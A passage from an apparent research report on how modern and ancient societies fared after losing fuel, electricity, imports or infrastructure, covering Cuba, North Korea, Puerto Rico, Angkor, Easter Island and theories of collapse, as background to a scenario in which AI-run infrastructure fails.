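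A longer shortage can also make violence less likely. It gives governments time to organise rations, as Chile's used a few days to bring in soldiers, and neighbours who have cooperated for a month have more reason to trust each other than they had at first. Severe hunger also leaves people with little energy to fight. In an experiment at the University of Minnesota in 1944 and 1945, 36 volunteers lived for six months on about 1,600 kilocalories a day. They became irritable and obsessed with food, but also weak, apathetic and withdrawn. The volunteers started out healthy and knew when the experiment would end, so they are a poor guide to how frightened families would behave. Still, people who have been starving for months are probably less dangerous than people who are well fed, armed and afraid of starving. If so, the risk of fighting would be greatest in the first weeks, when people could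 see supplies shrinking and most still had the strength and fuel to take somebody else's. Cuba and North Korea, which lost much of their imported fuel in the 1990s, are better evidence than any blackout of what happens after that.

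## What happened to modern societies that lost power, fuel or imports for months or years?

Cuba and North Korea both lost their cheap Soviet oil at the start of the 1990s, and both soon ran short of food. Cubans went hungry, but few starved. North Korea had a famine that killed between 240,000 and a million people, according to the better estimates. Neither country had a civil war, and neither government fell. Parts of Puerto Rico later went without mains electricity for most of a year, and Cuba ran short of fuel again, but neither crisis led to civil war.

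### Cuba after 1989

Before 1990 the Soviet Union bought Cuban sugar at generous prices and supplied cheap oil in return. The end of this arrangement and the American embargo together cut Cuba's foreign trade by 80%, according to *Childhood Atopic Diseases and Early Life Circumstances*, a study of allergies that also reviews the crisis. North Korea lost similar support at about the same time.

| Change in supply | Cuba, 1989 to 1992–93 | North Korea, 1990 to 1996–97 |
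|---|---|---|
| Oil imports | Down 53% | Down about 60% |
| Fertiliser | Imports down 77% | Supply down by roughly three-quarters |
| Food energy per person | Down 18% to 40% | No reliable figure, but government rations fell by about 80% |

The Cuban figures for oil and fertiliser come from Peter Rosset and Medea Benjamin's 1994 book *The Greening of the Revolution*. The North Korean figures are rough estimates by outsiders, because the country's government published almost nothing.

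Estimates of how much less Cubans ate differ by a factor of two. *Lifestyle Risk Factors and Cardiovascular Disease in Cubans and Cuban Americans* cites surveys in Havana and Cienfuegos which found that people ate 2,899 kilocalories a day in 1988 and 1,863 in 1993, a fall of 36%. The allergy study gives a 40% fall in the food energy available per person. A 1997 study by Richard Garfield and Sarah Santana, summarised in *Economic Sanctions Affecting Household Food and Nutrition Security*, puts that fall at only 18%.

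Body weights suggest that the larger figures are too high, or that the worst shortage was brief. The average Cuban lost 5.5 kilograms, according to *Psychological Changes following Weight Loss in Overweight and Obese Adults*. By a rule of thumb that Kevin Hall and colleagues published in 2011, an adult who eats 24 fewer kilocalories a day eventually loses about a kilogram. A lasting cut of 1,000 kilocalories a day would therefore mean losing about 40 kilograms, which few people would survive. The rule may not hold for so large a cut, but 40 kilograms is about seven times the average loss. Many Cubans probably got food that the surveys missed, from the black market or from relatives in the countryside.

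The quality of food also fell. Refined sugar rose from 18% to 26% of calories. In 1992 and 1993, about 50,000 people developed a nerve disease that damaged their eyesight or limbs, partly because they lacked B vitamins. The epidemic faded after the government gave vitamin tablets to the whole population.

The government kept its ration system going and found extra food for pregnant women. Food imports fell by about half while total trade fell by 80%, so food must have taken a much larger share of what Cuba could still afford to import. Cubans rode more than a million bicycles from China, ploughed with oxen and planted vegetables on empty city lots. In 1993 the government broke up most of the big state farms into cooperatives and let people use dollars, and in 1994 it let farmers sell their surplus at market prices. It also turned to tourism for foreign currency. *Cuba's cardiovascular risk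 factors* notes that incomes became less equal.

There is no accepted estimate of how many people the crisis killed. Cuba's official death rate rose from 6.4 per 1,000 people in 1989 to 7.2 in 1993, or about 9,000 more deaths a year in a country of 11 million. Part of that rise came from an ageing population. Old people fared worse than infants, whose official death rate kept falling, from 11.1 to 9.4 per 1,000 births. The extra rations and the clinics seem to have protected infants.

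Deaths from diabetes and heart disease fell sharply between 1997 and 2002, after the worst hunger was over, although some writers treat the fall as a benefit of eating less.

The most serious unrest was a riot on the Havana seafront on 5 August 1994. Police and government supporters put it down within hours. Fidel Castro then let people leave by sea, and more than 30,000 set out for Florida on rafts and small boats over the next few weeks. The economy did not recover until after 2000.

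### The famine in North Korea

North Korean farming needed fuel or electricity at almost every stage. Electric pumps irrigated the rice fields, tractors ploughed them, and factories used large amounts of energy to make fertiliser. After 1989 Moscow demanded the market price for its oil. According to the Association for Asian Studies' *North Korea's 1990s Famine in Historical Perspective*, irrigation then stopped, tractors stood idle and fertiliser production fell.

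The energy shortage also made itself worse, as the gas shortage did in Texas in 2021. Coal mines need electricity to pump out water, and North Korea's railways needed it to carry the coal, so each power cut left the power stations with less fuel. *Fuel and Famine* (Hayes, Von Hippel and Williams, 2000) concluded that the lack of energy was an immediate cause of the collapse in farming, and that farming could not make a lasting recovery until the energy shortage was fixed.

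North Korea's government blamed the famine on floods in 1995 and 1996. The floods did ruin crops and grain stores, but officials had been urging people to eat only two meals a day since 1991. Most people outside the farms depended on government rations. A working adult's full ration was about 700 grams of grain a day. By 1997 the average ration had fallen to about 128 grams, or about 450 kilocalories, and many people received nothing. People also planted hillsides, gathered wild plants and traded in illegal markets, so nobody knows how much they ate in total.

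North Korea asked for foreign food aid in 1995 and then restricted where aid workers could go. The government gave the army, officials and the capital priority for food. Stephan Haggard and Marcus Noland argue in *Famine in North Korea* (2007) that it also bought less food abroad as the aid arrived, and spent the money on other things. The death rate among children under five rose from 45 per 1,000 births in 1990 to 58 in 2000, according to *Public Health and International Partnerships in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea*.

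Estimates of total deaths from North Korea's famine ranged from about 200,000 to 3 million or more when Goodkind and West (2001) reviewed them. Some of the highest assumed that refugees' experience was typical of the whole country, although most refugees came from the north-east, where hunger was worst. Goodkind and West instead combined a survey of malnourished North Korean children with the pattern of deaths in China's famine of 1958 to 1961, and estimated 600,000 to 1 million deaths. Haggard and Noland (2008) use the same range in *Famine in North Korea Redux?* and put it at 3% to 5% of the population.

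A census in 2008 allowed a more direct method. Spoorenberg and Schwekendiek (2012), in *Demographic Changes in North Korea (1993-2008)*, started from the census of 1993 and projected the population forward, looking for birth and death rates that would produce the population counted in 2008. They then ran the projection again as if there had been no famine. Suppose the 1993 census counted 100,000 people aged 50, and at normal death rates 85,000 of them would have reached 65. If the 2008 census found only 83,000, the other 2,000 are excess deaths. (These numbers are invented.)

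Spoorenberg and Schwekendiek attribute 240,000 to 420,000 deaths to the famine, or between 1% and 2% of the population. They estimate that worsening living conditions caused 600,000 to 850,000 excess deaths over the full 15 years. That range is similar to older estimates for the famine alone, but it covers a much longer period. Their famine estimate is probably the best available, though it relies on two censuses by a government that had reason to hide the deaths.

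Refugees described soldiers robbing farms and public executions of people who had stolen food. No outsider has confirmed an organised revolt.

### Why did only one of them have a famine?

Cuba lost about as much of its oil and fertiliser as North Korea did, so the size of the initial loss does not explain the difference. Geography explains some of it. Cuba is warm enough to grow vegetables all year, whereas less than a fifth of North Korea is suitable for crops and its winters are bitterly cold. Cuba could also earn foreign currency from beach tourism, and Cubans had relatives in Florida who could send money. North Korea had defaulted on its foreign debts and had few ways to earn foreign currency.

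The two governments also made different choices. Cuba let farmers sell food, gave extra rations to vulnerable people and, in 1994, let people leave the country. North Korea punished people for trading and for crossing the border to find food in China, even when it had no food to give them.

Cuba avoided famine even though it too had one party and a censored press, so a dictatorship can evidently prevent a famine if it wants to and has the means. Amartya Sen has argued that famines don't occur in democracies with a free press, because their rulers hear bad news early and fear the voters, but that can't be what protected Cuba.

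Comparing only two countries that differ in so many ways can't show how much each difference mattered. But distribution must have mattered a lot in North Korea. Giving a million people an extra 1,000 kilocalories a day would take about 100,000 tonnes of grain a year. Foreign donors sent several times that amount in 1997, and people still starved.

### Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria

Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico, an American territory of about 3.3 million people, on 20 September 2017 and cut off power to the whole island. Just over half of customers had electricity again by the end of December, and the utility did not reconnect the last of them until August 2018, almost eleven months after the storm. The storm had brought down most of the power lines, and the utility was bankrupt and short of spare parts and workers. After the grid collapse of April 2025, when the lines were still standing,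 operators restored power in about two days.

The official death toll stood at 64 for months, because it included only deaths that doctors had certified as caused by the hurricane. Researchers then estimated excess deaths in three ways:

| Study (all 2018) | Method | Period | Excess deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santos-Lozada and Howard | Death records, compared with the average for the same months of 2010 to 2016 | September to December | 1,139 |
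| Santos-Burgoa and colleagues, George Washington University | Death records, adjusted for age, season and people leaving the island | September to February | 2,975 (range 2,658 to 3,290) |
| Kishore and colleagues, Harvard | Survey of 3,299 households | 20 September to 31 December | 4,645 (range 793 to 8,498) |

The Harvard figure got the most attention but is the least precise. The surveyed households reported 38 deaths among about 9,500 people, so each death represented about 350 on the island, and a few more or fewer would have changed the total by more than a thousand. The survey's advantage was that the team could do it when the government would not release its death records.

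Alexis Santos-Lozada and Jeffrey Howard used actual records, but their comparison with earlier years misses some deaths because so many people had left. Puerto Rico normally had about 2,400 deaths a month, and the George Washington team estimated that the population fell by 8% between September and February. If those who left were typical, the normal monthly total would have been about 190 lower by February. The team's own figure of 2,975 allows for this and covers two more months, so it is the best of the three. The Puerto Rican government adopted it in August 2018.

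Most of these people died after the storm had passed. In the Harvard survey, households blamed about a third of the deaths on delayed or interrupted medical care. About 14% of households had trouble getting medicines, and nearly 10% included someone who needed electric breathing equipment. Dialysis centres ran on generators and shortened their sessions. Patients on the island of Vieques, which had lost its dialysis unit, had to fly to the main island for every treatment. In the George Washington study, the risk of dying was highest and stayed elevated longest for people in the poorest municipalities.

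By the end of December, the surveyed households had gone without running water for an average of 68 days. People drank bottled water, queued at tankers and filled containers from mountain springs and streams. Some caught leptospirosis, a bacterial disease spread through water contaminated by animals' urine. In the town of Dorado, some people took water from wells on a site that the federal government had listed because of toxic waste.

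Help from outside was enormous but slow. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) sent food and water for months, and army engineers installed generators at hospitals and waterworks. But FEMA later admitted that its warehouse on the island had been nearly empty when Maria hit, because it had just sent the supplies to victims of Hurricane Irma. It also hired a one-woman company in Atlanta to provide 30 million meals and cancelled the contract after receiving 50,000. Meanwhile, the chef José Andrés organised volunteers and local kitchens, which served more than three million meals. A navy hospital ship with 250 beds spent its first weeks mostly empty, partly because patients needed a referral from a local hospital and telephones were down.

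Public order mostly held, and police recorded about 700 murders in 2017, about as many as the year before. In January 2018, however, 32 people were murdered in 11 days, twice as many as in the same days of 2017. Thousands of police officers were calling in sick at the time because they had not received overtime pay. The absences suggest that a government needs working payroll systems to keep order through a long outage, although nobody has shown that they caused the murders.

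### Cuba's second crisis

Cuba's whole grid failed on 18 October 2024 and at least four more times by the end of 2025. The Rio Times' *Cuba Energy Crisis Explained* (2026) attributes the failures to ageing power stations and scarce fuel. Both problems were old, but the fuel shortage became far worse in January 2026.

Cuba needs about 100,000 barrels of oil a day and produces around 40% of that, according to *Impact of the oil blockade on humanitarian needs* (2026), a briefing by the humanitarian research organisation ACAPS. Venezuela supplied 61% of Cuba's oil in 2025, but stopped after the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Mexico suspended its shipments later that month, as the US government threatened tariffs on any country that sold oil to Cuba.

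Cuba's grid failed again on 18 September, after two high-voltage lines went down one after the other. Morales (2026), in *Cuba's Power Grid Faces Slow Recovery After Eighth Nationwide Blackout in 2026*, counts this as the eighth national blackout of the year, while CBS News' *Cuba's power grid collapses again, leaving millions without electricity* calls it at least the sixth since January. In October a line failure cut off two eastern provinces (The Rio Times, *Cuba Grid Fails Again in 2 Eastern Provinces*, 2026).

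Cuban engineers have restarted the grid after every collapse, which is encouraging evidence that a poor country with old equipment can recover from a total blackout. After the collapse on Monday 6 July, they had reconnected the grid by Wednesday. But power stations had too little fuel, and that day their output fell 2,341 megawatts short of demand, the largest gap on record according to Diario de Cuba's *El sistema eléctrico en Cuba pende de un hilo* (2026).

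By early December the shortage was smaller but still severe. The state utility expected to have 1,255 megawatts available on the evening of 4 December, against demand of 2,850, and planned to cut off 1,625 megawatts, or 57% of demand. Cubadebate's *La UNE pronostica una afectación de 1625 MW en horario pico* (2026) reports that some part of the country had been without power at every hour of the previous day. Cuba's new solar farms had produced up to 687 megawatts around noon that day, but they can't generate power after sunset, when demand peaks. ACAPS found in April that people in urban and rural areas were losing power for 12 to 20 hours a day, and sometimes for two or three days at a time.

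Cuba's power cuts also interrupted its water supply. The country's 3,331 pumping stations should run for 18 to 24 hours a day, but some ran for only two, according to Translating Cuba's *Cuba's Government Calls the Impact of US Sanctions "Devastating"*. The 480 most important stations supply 70% to 80% of the population. Only 145 of them are on circuits that the utility exempts from power cuts, and 73 have generators, so at least 262 stop whenever their district loses power. In early November, the head of the water authority said that disruptions were affecting 2,681,770 people (more than a quarter of the population), as Xinhua's *Over 2.6 mln Cubans lack access to sufficient water* (2026) reports.

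ACAPS reported that nearly 72,000 people in Holguín province were getting water less than once every 20 days. Household tanks don't last that long, so people dig wells, carry water from rivers and wait for tankers, which also need diesel. They survive, but the unsafe water raises their risk of hepatitis and diarrhoea.

Cubans are eating badly as well. The country imports more than 90% of its cereals, and its food production fell by more than half between 2021 and 2025. Even in 2024, 29% of people were eating only two meals a day and 4% only one. In the first three months of 2026, hospitals could not carry out about 96,400 operations because of power cuts, and about 3,000 dialysis patients had their treatment disrupted.

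There is no reliable estimate of excess deaths yet. *Impact of economic sanctions on child health in Cuba* (Escobedo, de Armas and colleagues, 2026) reports that infant mortality had risen from 4.0 to 9.9 per 1,000 births. It also gives a rate of 8.3 for all children under five. Because deaths under five include infant deaths, the two figures can't describe the same year. Infant mortality began rising long before the oil stopped, which shows how weak the health system already was.

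Protests have become much more common. ACAPS cites a count of about 115 in the first quarter of 2026. March had 100 of them, the most in any month since the count began in 2018. People mostly bang pots in the street, but on 14 March protesters burned a Communist Party office in the town of Morón. In mid-November, residents of a Havana suburb who had been without power for more than a week set fire to a bridge (Salinas, 2026, *Residents of Calabazar, Boyeros Take to Streets After Prolonged Power Outage*). Electricity returned soon afterwards. If people elsewhere conclude that setting fires gets their power restored, they may set more. But the protests are still aimed at the state, and neighbours are not fighting each other for food.

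Far more Cubans have emigrated than have rioted. ACAPS estimates that the population has fallen by at least 18% since 2021, from more than 11 million to under nine million. Emigration relieves pressure in the short run, because people who leave don't need rations and often send money home, but it also takes away engineers and doctors. Foreign aid is modest. The United Nations had received $47.6 million of the $94 million it wanted for Cuba, according to EFE's *ONU destaca el apoyo en Cuba a más de un millón* (2026). The amount received is about $5 for each person on the island.

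### The four crises side by side

| | Cuba, 1990s | North Korea, 1990s | Puerto Rico, 2017–18 | Cuba, since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Worst for about five years | Famine for about five years, shortages for longer | Up to 11 months without power | More than two years so far |
| Share of supply lost | Half of oil imports, 77% of fertiliser imports | 60% of oil imports, three-quarters of fertiliser | All mains electricity, then nearly half of customers after three months | 57% of evening electricity demand in December 2026 |
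| Outside help | Little aid, but tourists and money from relatives | Large food aid from 1995 | Large federal aid, slow to arrive | Small UN programme, occasional oil shipments |
| Government control | Firm | Firm and brutal | Intact, with a spell of police absences | Firm, with growing protest |
| Deaths | No accepted estimate, perhaps thousands a year | 240,000 to 1 million | 1,139 to 4,645, officially 2,975 | No estimate yet |
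| Organised violence | None, one large riot | No confirmed revolt, executions by the state | None | None, some arson at protests |

The societies that lost the largest share of their supply did not always have the highest death rates. Puerto Rico lost all its mains electricity and about one person in a thousand died, while North Korea kept some of its power and at least ten times that proportion died. Death rates also depend on how long the shortage lasts and whether food reaches the people who need it.

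The last row is reassuring, but the state stayed strong in all four places. The list leaves out Yemen and Syria, which also lost most of their electricity in the 2010s and had terrible wars. Those wars aren't evidence that shortages cause war, because in both countries the fighting came first and wrecked the grid. But without such places, the list isn't evidence that people stay peaceful when a government is already weak.

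None of the four lost its infrastructure because AI failed. Cuba's engineers know how to run their grid but lack the oil. After an AI failure, a country might have full tanks of oil but nobody able to operate the pumps. In that respect, an AI failure would be easier to survive than a blockade, because people can often improvise controls but can't improvise oil. However, Cuba and North Korea lost their imports over several years, which gave Cuba time to buy bicycles and train oxen. A country whose AI controllers all stopped at once would have to manage with whatever it already had.

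All four could also rely on places elsewhere that were still functioning. Cubans could emigrate, North Korea received grain from countries with a surplus, and Puerto Rico got transformers and line crews from the mainland. In 2017 the rest of the United States had about 100 times Puerto Rico's population, and nearly all of those people had electricity, but restoring the island's last connections still took almost eleven months.

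## Did earlier civilisations collapse through failed infrastructure or exhausted resources?

Archaeologists know of no civilisation that collapsed only because its infrastructure failed. Angkor, the medieval capital of Cambodia, comes closest, but many of its people had probably left before its canals broke down. The evidence that exhausted resources caused collapses has also weakened. Easter Island, long the standard example, lost its forest but apparently kept most of its people until Europeans arrived. Older cases are still worth studying because some involve governments that disappeared, unlike those of Cuba or Puerto Rico.

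### The canals of Angkor

In the 13th century Angkor was the most extensive city in the world. *Perspectives on the 'Collapse' of Angkor and the Khmer Empire* (Evans, Polkinghorne and colleagues, 2023) puts the population of the city and its surroundings at 700,000 to 900,000. Over some 600 years, the Khmer built canals, embankments, moats and reservoirs there to hold back monsoon floods and store water for rice. Then two droughts, each lasting decades, struck in the mid-14th and early 15th centuries, with unusually heavy monsoons between them.

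Penny, Zachreson and colleagues (2018), in *The demise of Angkor*, tested whether floods could have wrecked this system. They turned archaeologists' maps into a network of 1,013 links, mostly canals, and 617 junctions and reservoirs. Their simulation runs as follows:

1. Water enters from the rivers and divides at each junction in proportion to the size of the canals leading out of it.
2. A flood increases the flow everywhere, but by a different random amount in each canal.
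3. Where the water runs much faster than normal, it erodes the canal, which can then carry more.
4. Where the water runs much slower than normal, it drops silt, and the canal can then carry less.
5. The water divides again among the altered canals, and the process repeats until the damage stops changing.

Suppose a river splits evenly between two canals, and a flood runs harder in the left one. The flood digs that canal deeper, so it now takes more of the water, say, 60%. The right canal slows and silts up, which sends still more water to the left. Fields along the right canal go dry even though the river carries as much water as before.

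Penny and colleagues measured the damage on a scale from 0, where the water divides as it did before the flood, to 1, where all of it runs down a single path. Small floods caused almost no damage. In floods above a certain size, erosion and silting reinforced each other and the damage spread through the network. The change was abrupt, as in the coupled networks of Buldyrev and colleagues, so centuries of ordinary monsoons would have given little warning.

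The worst damage in the simulation was at the forks nearest the rivers. This agrees with what archaeologists have found. The Siem Reap canal eroded to as much as eight metres below the surface and seems to have taken most of the water from a neighbouring river.

However, nobody can measure how easily a medieval canal eroded, so Penny and colleagues had to try a wide range of values. They showed that the network could have failed in this way, but not that it did. Their model also leaves out repairs, although the Khmer had been patching the system for centuries. In the paper, they concluded only that the breakdown played a role in the city's decline. In their article for the public in The Conversation, *How huge floods and complex infrastructure could have triggered ancient Angkor's demise*, they went further and claimed that cascading failures "ultimately toppled the entire city".

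### Who left first?

Four months later, Penny, Hall and colleagues (2019) published evidence against that stronger claim in *Geoarchaeological evidence from Angkor, Cambodia, reveals a gradual decline*. They examined mud from the moat around Angkor Thom, the city's walled centre. People in a busy city light fires, clear vegetation and disturb the soil, which leaves charcoal, pollen and mineral dust in the mud. These traces began to decline together in about 1316. By the end of the century, nobody was clearing the swamp plants that had overgrown the moat.

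The decline therefore began decades before the first of the great droughts and more than a century before 1431, when an army from Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, occupied Angkor. Penny and colleagues suggest that failing waterworks did not drive out the ruling class. The waterworks may instead have failed because the people who paid for and organised repairs had already left.

This order of events is likely but not certain. Radiocarbon dates put the erosion of the Siem Reap canal between 1268 and 1423, most probably around 1345, so it could have started before 1316. The mud comes from only one spot in a huge city, but a survey of pottery at many sites also found that the settled area shrank during the 14th century. If Penny and colleagues are right, Angkor's institutions weakened before its infrastructure, the reverse of the order in the collapse scenario. The two declines could also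 have made each other worse, since broken canals would have meant less rice for the officials and craftsmen who remained.

By about 1900, only 10,000 to 18,000 people lived in the whole province around Angkor. A fall from 750,000 to 15,000 is a loss of 98%, but over 600 years it averages less than 0.7% a year. Cuba, by comparison, has lost about 4% of its population a year since 2021. Angkor's decline was uneven, and faster in the 14th century, but it still fits the "large" and "lasting" parts of the definition of collapse much better than the "rapid" part.

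Evans and colleagues report no archaeological sign that anyone violently destroyed the capital. Later capitals were too small to have taken in all its people, so its population may have shrunk as the food supply became less secure. Villagers continued to live around the old city into the 16th and 17th centuries.

Koh Ker, briefly the Khmer capital in the 10th century, is a clearer case of infrastructure failure. A single dam seven kilometres long supplied up to 85% of its water, and the dam failed because of flaws in its construction. Some archaeologists think this helped persuade the court to move back to Angkor. But many people stayed at Koh Ker until the 15th century, so the dam's failure may have led the government to leave, but not the whole population.

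Relying on large waterworks does not always end badly either. Anuradhapura, in Sri Lanka, depended on reservoirs and was the island's capital for almost 1,500 years, according to *From village to state, and back again*.

Angkor's network may have been dangerous mainly because it was so hard to change. Evans and colleagues describe the archaeologist Roland Fletcher's argument that the system was too large and interconnected for anyone to alter quickly. Each generation laid out its fields and temples around canals that earlier generations had dug, so moving one canal would have disrupted many others. This resembles what Hendrycks and colleagues fear about AI, although Angkor's network took centuries to become so hard to change.

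### Easter Island and the vanishing forest

The AI scenario does not depend on resource exhaustion. But many people believe exhaustion has destroyed whole societies, and the usual example is Easter Island.

Easter Island, which its people call Rapa Nui, covers 164 square kilometres in the Pacific and lies more than 1,900 kilometres from its nearest inhabited neighbour. In the familiar story, which researchers call the ecocide theory, about 15,000 islanders cut down their palm forest while building giant statues. Hunger, war and cannibalism followed in the 1600s, leaving the 1,500 to 3,000 people whom European visitors saw in the 1700s.

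Brander and Taylor (1998), in *The Simple Economics of Easter Island*, expressed the story as two equations, adapted from a model of predators and prey:

dS/dt = rS(1 − S/K) − αβLS

dL/dt = L(b − d + φαβS)

S is the stock of forest and soil, L is the number of people and t is time in decades. The first equation subtracts the harvest from natural regrowth. A small stock regrows at the rate r, and growth slows to nothing as the stock nears its maximum, K. The harvest is αβLS, where α is how productive workers are and β is the share of their labour that goes into harvesting. The harvest rises with S because people gather more from a full forest than from a depleted one.

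In the second equation, b − d is the birth rate minus the death rate when there is nothing to harvest, so it is negative. Each person's harvest is αβS, and φ measures how much a bigger harvest raises births or lowers deaths.

Brander and Taylor set K at 12,000 units, r at 0.04, α at 0.00001, β at 0.4, b − d at −0.1 and φ at 4. Anderies and Bozicevic, at Arizona State University, give the same values in their computer version of the model. The simulation starts with 40 settlers in about AD 400, when the stock is full. Their numbers grow by

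−0.1 + 4 × 0.00001 × 0.4 × 12,000 = 0.092

or 9.2% a decade, which doubles the population about every 75 years. Growth stops only when the stock has fallen to 6,250 units. By then there are about 10,000 people, and they harvest 250 units a decade while only about 120 grow back. The stock therefore keeps falling, people have less to eat, and the population declines for centuries. It overshoots because births and deaths respond to how much forest is left, and a large forest can hide the fact that people are cutting it faster than it grows. The island could have supported about 4,800 people indefinitely.

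In the simulation, the population peaks about 900 years after settlement, and the stock reaches its lowest point around the year 1500. By 1722, when Dutch ships arrived and found perhaps 3,000 people, the simulated population has fallen to about 3,800.

Brander and Taylor also argue that most other Polynesian islands had no such crash because their palms grew faster. They identify Easter Island's palm as a species that takes 40 to 60 years to bear fruit, while the common palms elsewhere take seven to ten. If the resource's growth rate, r, rises from 0.04 to 0.35 in their model, the population peaks at 42,245 and settles at 41,927, a drop too small for archaeologists to notice. The Easter Islanders may not have noticed the problem, because the stock shrank by at most 5% in a typical lifetime.

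The model's good fit depends on an early settlement date, but most researchers now think Polynesians arrived much later, in about 1250. If 40 settlers arrive then, the same equations give about 2,600 people in 1722, which is close to the Dutch figure. But in the model the population is still growing and more than nine-tenths of the stock is intact, while the real island had lost its palm forest by then. Other values for r or α might fix this, but a model that needs new values whenever the settlement date changes is weak evidence for what happened.

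The archaeologist Terry Hunt has argued that rats, which came with the settlers, also helped destroy the forest by eating so many palm seeds that it could not regrow. If so, we can infer little from the loss of trees about how many people lived there.

### What the islanders' DNA shows

A population crash leaves traces in the DNA of the survivors' descendants. When few people are left, later generations inherit all their DNA from them, so certain genetic variants turn up together more often than chance would predict. Each generation reshuffles the DNA and weakens these associations, fastest between variants that lie far apart. Geneticists can use the strength of the associations at different distances to estimate how large the breeding population was at different times.

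*Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas* (Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues, 2024) looked for signs of a population crash in the DNA of 15 islanders whose remains are in a French museum. Most of them probably lived after the Dutch visit but were born before the 1860s, so their DNA should show any crash in the 1600s. The researchers simulated many possible population histories. All included a bottleneck when a few settlers founded the population, and some included a second in the 1600s that left 10% or 50% of the people alive. The real genomes did not fit a severe second bottleneck of the kind the ecocide theory requires.

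This method is much better at detecting a population loss of 90% than one of 20%, so it can't rule out a century of hunger or a modest decline. It also estimates the breeding population, not the total population. But *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience* reaches a similar conclusion from different evidence, radiocarbon dates combined with records of the island's past environment. Together, the two studies make a large population crash before 1722 unlikely.

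The island's population did collapse later. In the 1860s slave raiders from Peru kidnapped a third of the islanders. Smallpox then killed most of the rest, and only about 110 people remained. Moreno-Mayar told the University of Copenhagen (2024) that the idea of ecological suicide is "part of a colonial narrative". Whatever the theory's origins, the genomes are good evidence against it. The islanders did exhaust the timber they needed for ocean-going canoes, but they went on farming.

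Ancient Mesopotamia, now Iraq, is a stronger case for exhaustion. Irrigation there left salt in the soil, and Brander and Taylor cite estimates that crop yields fell by about half in the 300 years before 2000 BC. The decline contributed to the fall of the city of Ur, but it was slow enough that people had about ten generations to move or switch to hardier crops. In the model by Moersdorf and colleagues, a lasting loss of electricity and industry cuts maize yields by nearly half in two years.

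### Trade at the end of the Late Bronze Age

Around 1200 BC several states fell within a few decades. The Hittite empire in what is now Turkey broke up, the palaces of Greece burned and attackers destroyed the Syrian port of Ugarit. Egypt survived but lost much of its power. These states had traded heavily with one another, especially in the copper and tin used to make bronze. A ship that sank off Uluburun, in Turkey, about a century earlier was carrying ten tonnes of copper and one of tin.

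The archaeologist Eric Cline argued in *1177 B.C.* (2014) that drought, earthquakes, invasion and revolt struck together, and that broken trade links spread the damage. In a modern network, this would be called a common-cause failure followed by a cascade. In 2023, Sturt Manning and colleagues found some support for the drought in tree rings from central Turkey, which pointed to three very dry years from 1198 to 1196 BC. But drought also struck places that survived, and archaeologists still disagree about how much destruction there was. Jesse Millek re-examined 153 supposed destructions from this period and concluded that about three-fifths had the wrong date, rested on little evidence or never happened.

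Trade mattered more to palace rulers than to most of their subjects. Rulers needed tin to make bronze weapons for their armies, but farmers could keep using old bronze sickles or stone ones. However, the Hittites imported grain during shortages, so some cities may have depended on ships for food, though nobody knows how many.

### Tainter, Diamond and Kemp

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter proposes a general explanation of collapse in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). He argues that societies solve problems by becoming more complex. They add officials, soldiers, laws and canals, which people then have to feed or maintain. The first additions bring large benefits, but later ones bring less. Suppose a kingdom's first canal waters enough land to feed 1,000 people, and its tenth, which takes just as much work, waters enough to feed 100. If maintaining the tenth uses the food of 120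 people, the kingdom loses food by keeping it. A society in that position has little to spare when a drought or an invasion comes, and its people may find they are better off if they stop paying taxes and live in smaller groups.

Tainter defines collapse as a rapid and significant loss of social complexity, and argues that it can be a sensible way to save effort. This helps to explain why farmers often did not defend the state that taxed them, but it is a cold way to describe events in which many people died. The theory is also hard to test, because nobody has a good measure of complexity or its benefits.

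The geographer Jared Diamond, in *Collapse* (2005), lists five factors that contribute to a society's collapse: environmental damage, climate change, hostile neighbours, the loss of trading partners and the way the society responds to its problems. He considers the last decisive, and contrasts Easter Island with societies such as Japan, whose rulers protected their forests in time. Critics contend that Diamond picks convenient cases and overlooks the people who carried on afterwards, as Evans and colleagues report. The DNA evidence seriously weakens his best-known example, Easter Island. His fifth factor is also too flexible, because a historian who knows that a society fell can nearly always find a bad decision that preceded it.

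In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Luke Kemp, a researcher on catastrophic risk at the University of Cambridge, explains collapse mainly through inequality. He uses "Goliaths" to mean societies in which a few people dominate the rest by force. Kemp argues that their elites take more and more for themselves, fight one another for power and leave ordinary people with little reason to defend the system. Eventually, he argues, a shock that a fairer society might have survived brings it down.

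Kemp's book draws on more data than the other two. It covers more than 300 states, according to Peace Magazine's *Goliath's Curse* (2026). Kirkus Reviews' *Goliath's Curse* quotes an average lifespan of 326 years for a state and 155 years for the largest states. If the risk of ending were the same every year, an average state would have a 74% chance of lasting another century and one of the largest a 52% chance, but the risk does not seem to be constant. The encyclopaedia article *Goliath's Curse* traces the book's research to a paper by Marten Scheffer, Kemp and four others on the survival of premodern states. The paper found that a state's risk of ending rose over roughly its first two centuries and then levelled off.

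These figures measure something broader than collapse, because a state can also end when a foreign king takes it over and keeps its tax collectors, as happened in England in 1066. The shorter life of large states also doesn't show that inequality was to blame, because many large empires were recent conquests that only one ruler could hold together. Peace Magazine notes that Kemp himself admits 99.99% of the people who lived in these millennia are missing from the historical record, which makes it hard to know how they felt about their rulers. Reviewers have also objected to the book's ambition. The encyclopaedia article quotes Andrew Lynch of the *Irish Times*, who places it in the "great unifying theory" genre. Resilience's *'Goliath's Curse'* (2026) criticises Kemp for failing to identify a way forward, but that doesn't affect whether his account of the past is right.

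All three theories can explain Angkor:

| | Main source of weakness | What it would emphasise at Angkor | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tainter | Extra complexity brings less and less benefit | Canals that cost more to maintain than they returned | Complexity is hard to measure |
| Diamond | Environmental damage and a poor response to it | Cleared forests, silt and drought | Easter Island no longer fits well |
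| Kemp | Inequality and self-serving elites | Huge temples, and rulers who left | Few records of ordinary people |

Three different theories fit the same case here, so fitting a case after the event is only weak evidence for a theory. A better test would be to study many societies with costly canals, damaged land or greedy rulers and count how many survived. Scheffer and colleagues come closest to this, but their evidence is about the age of states and cannot show which cause mattered most.

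### Ancient farmers and modern cities

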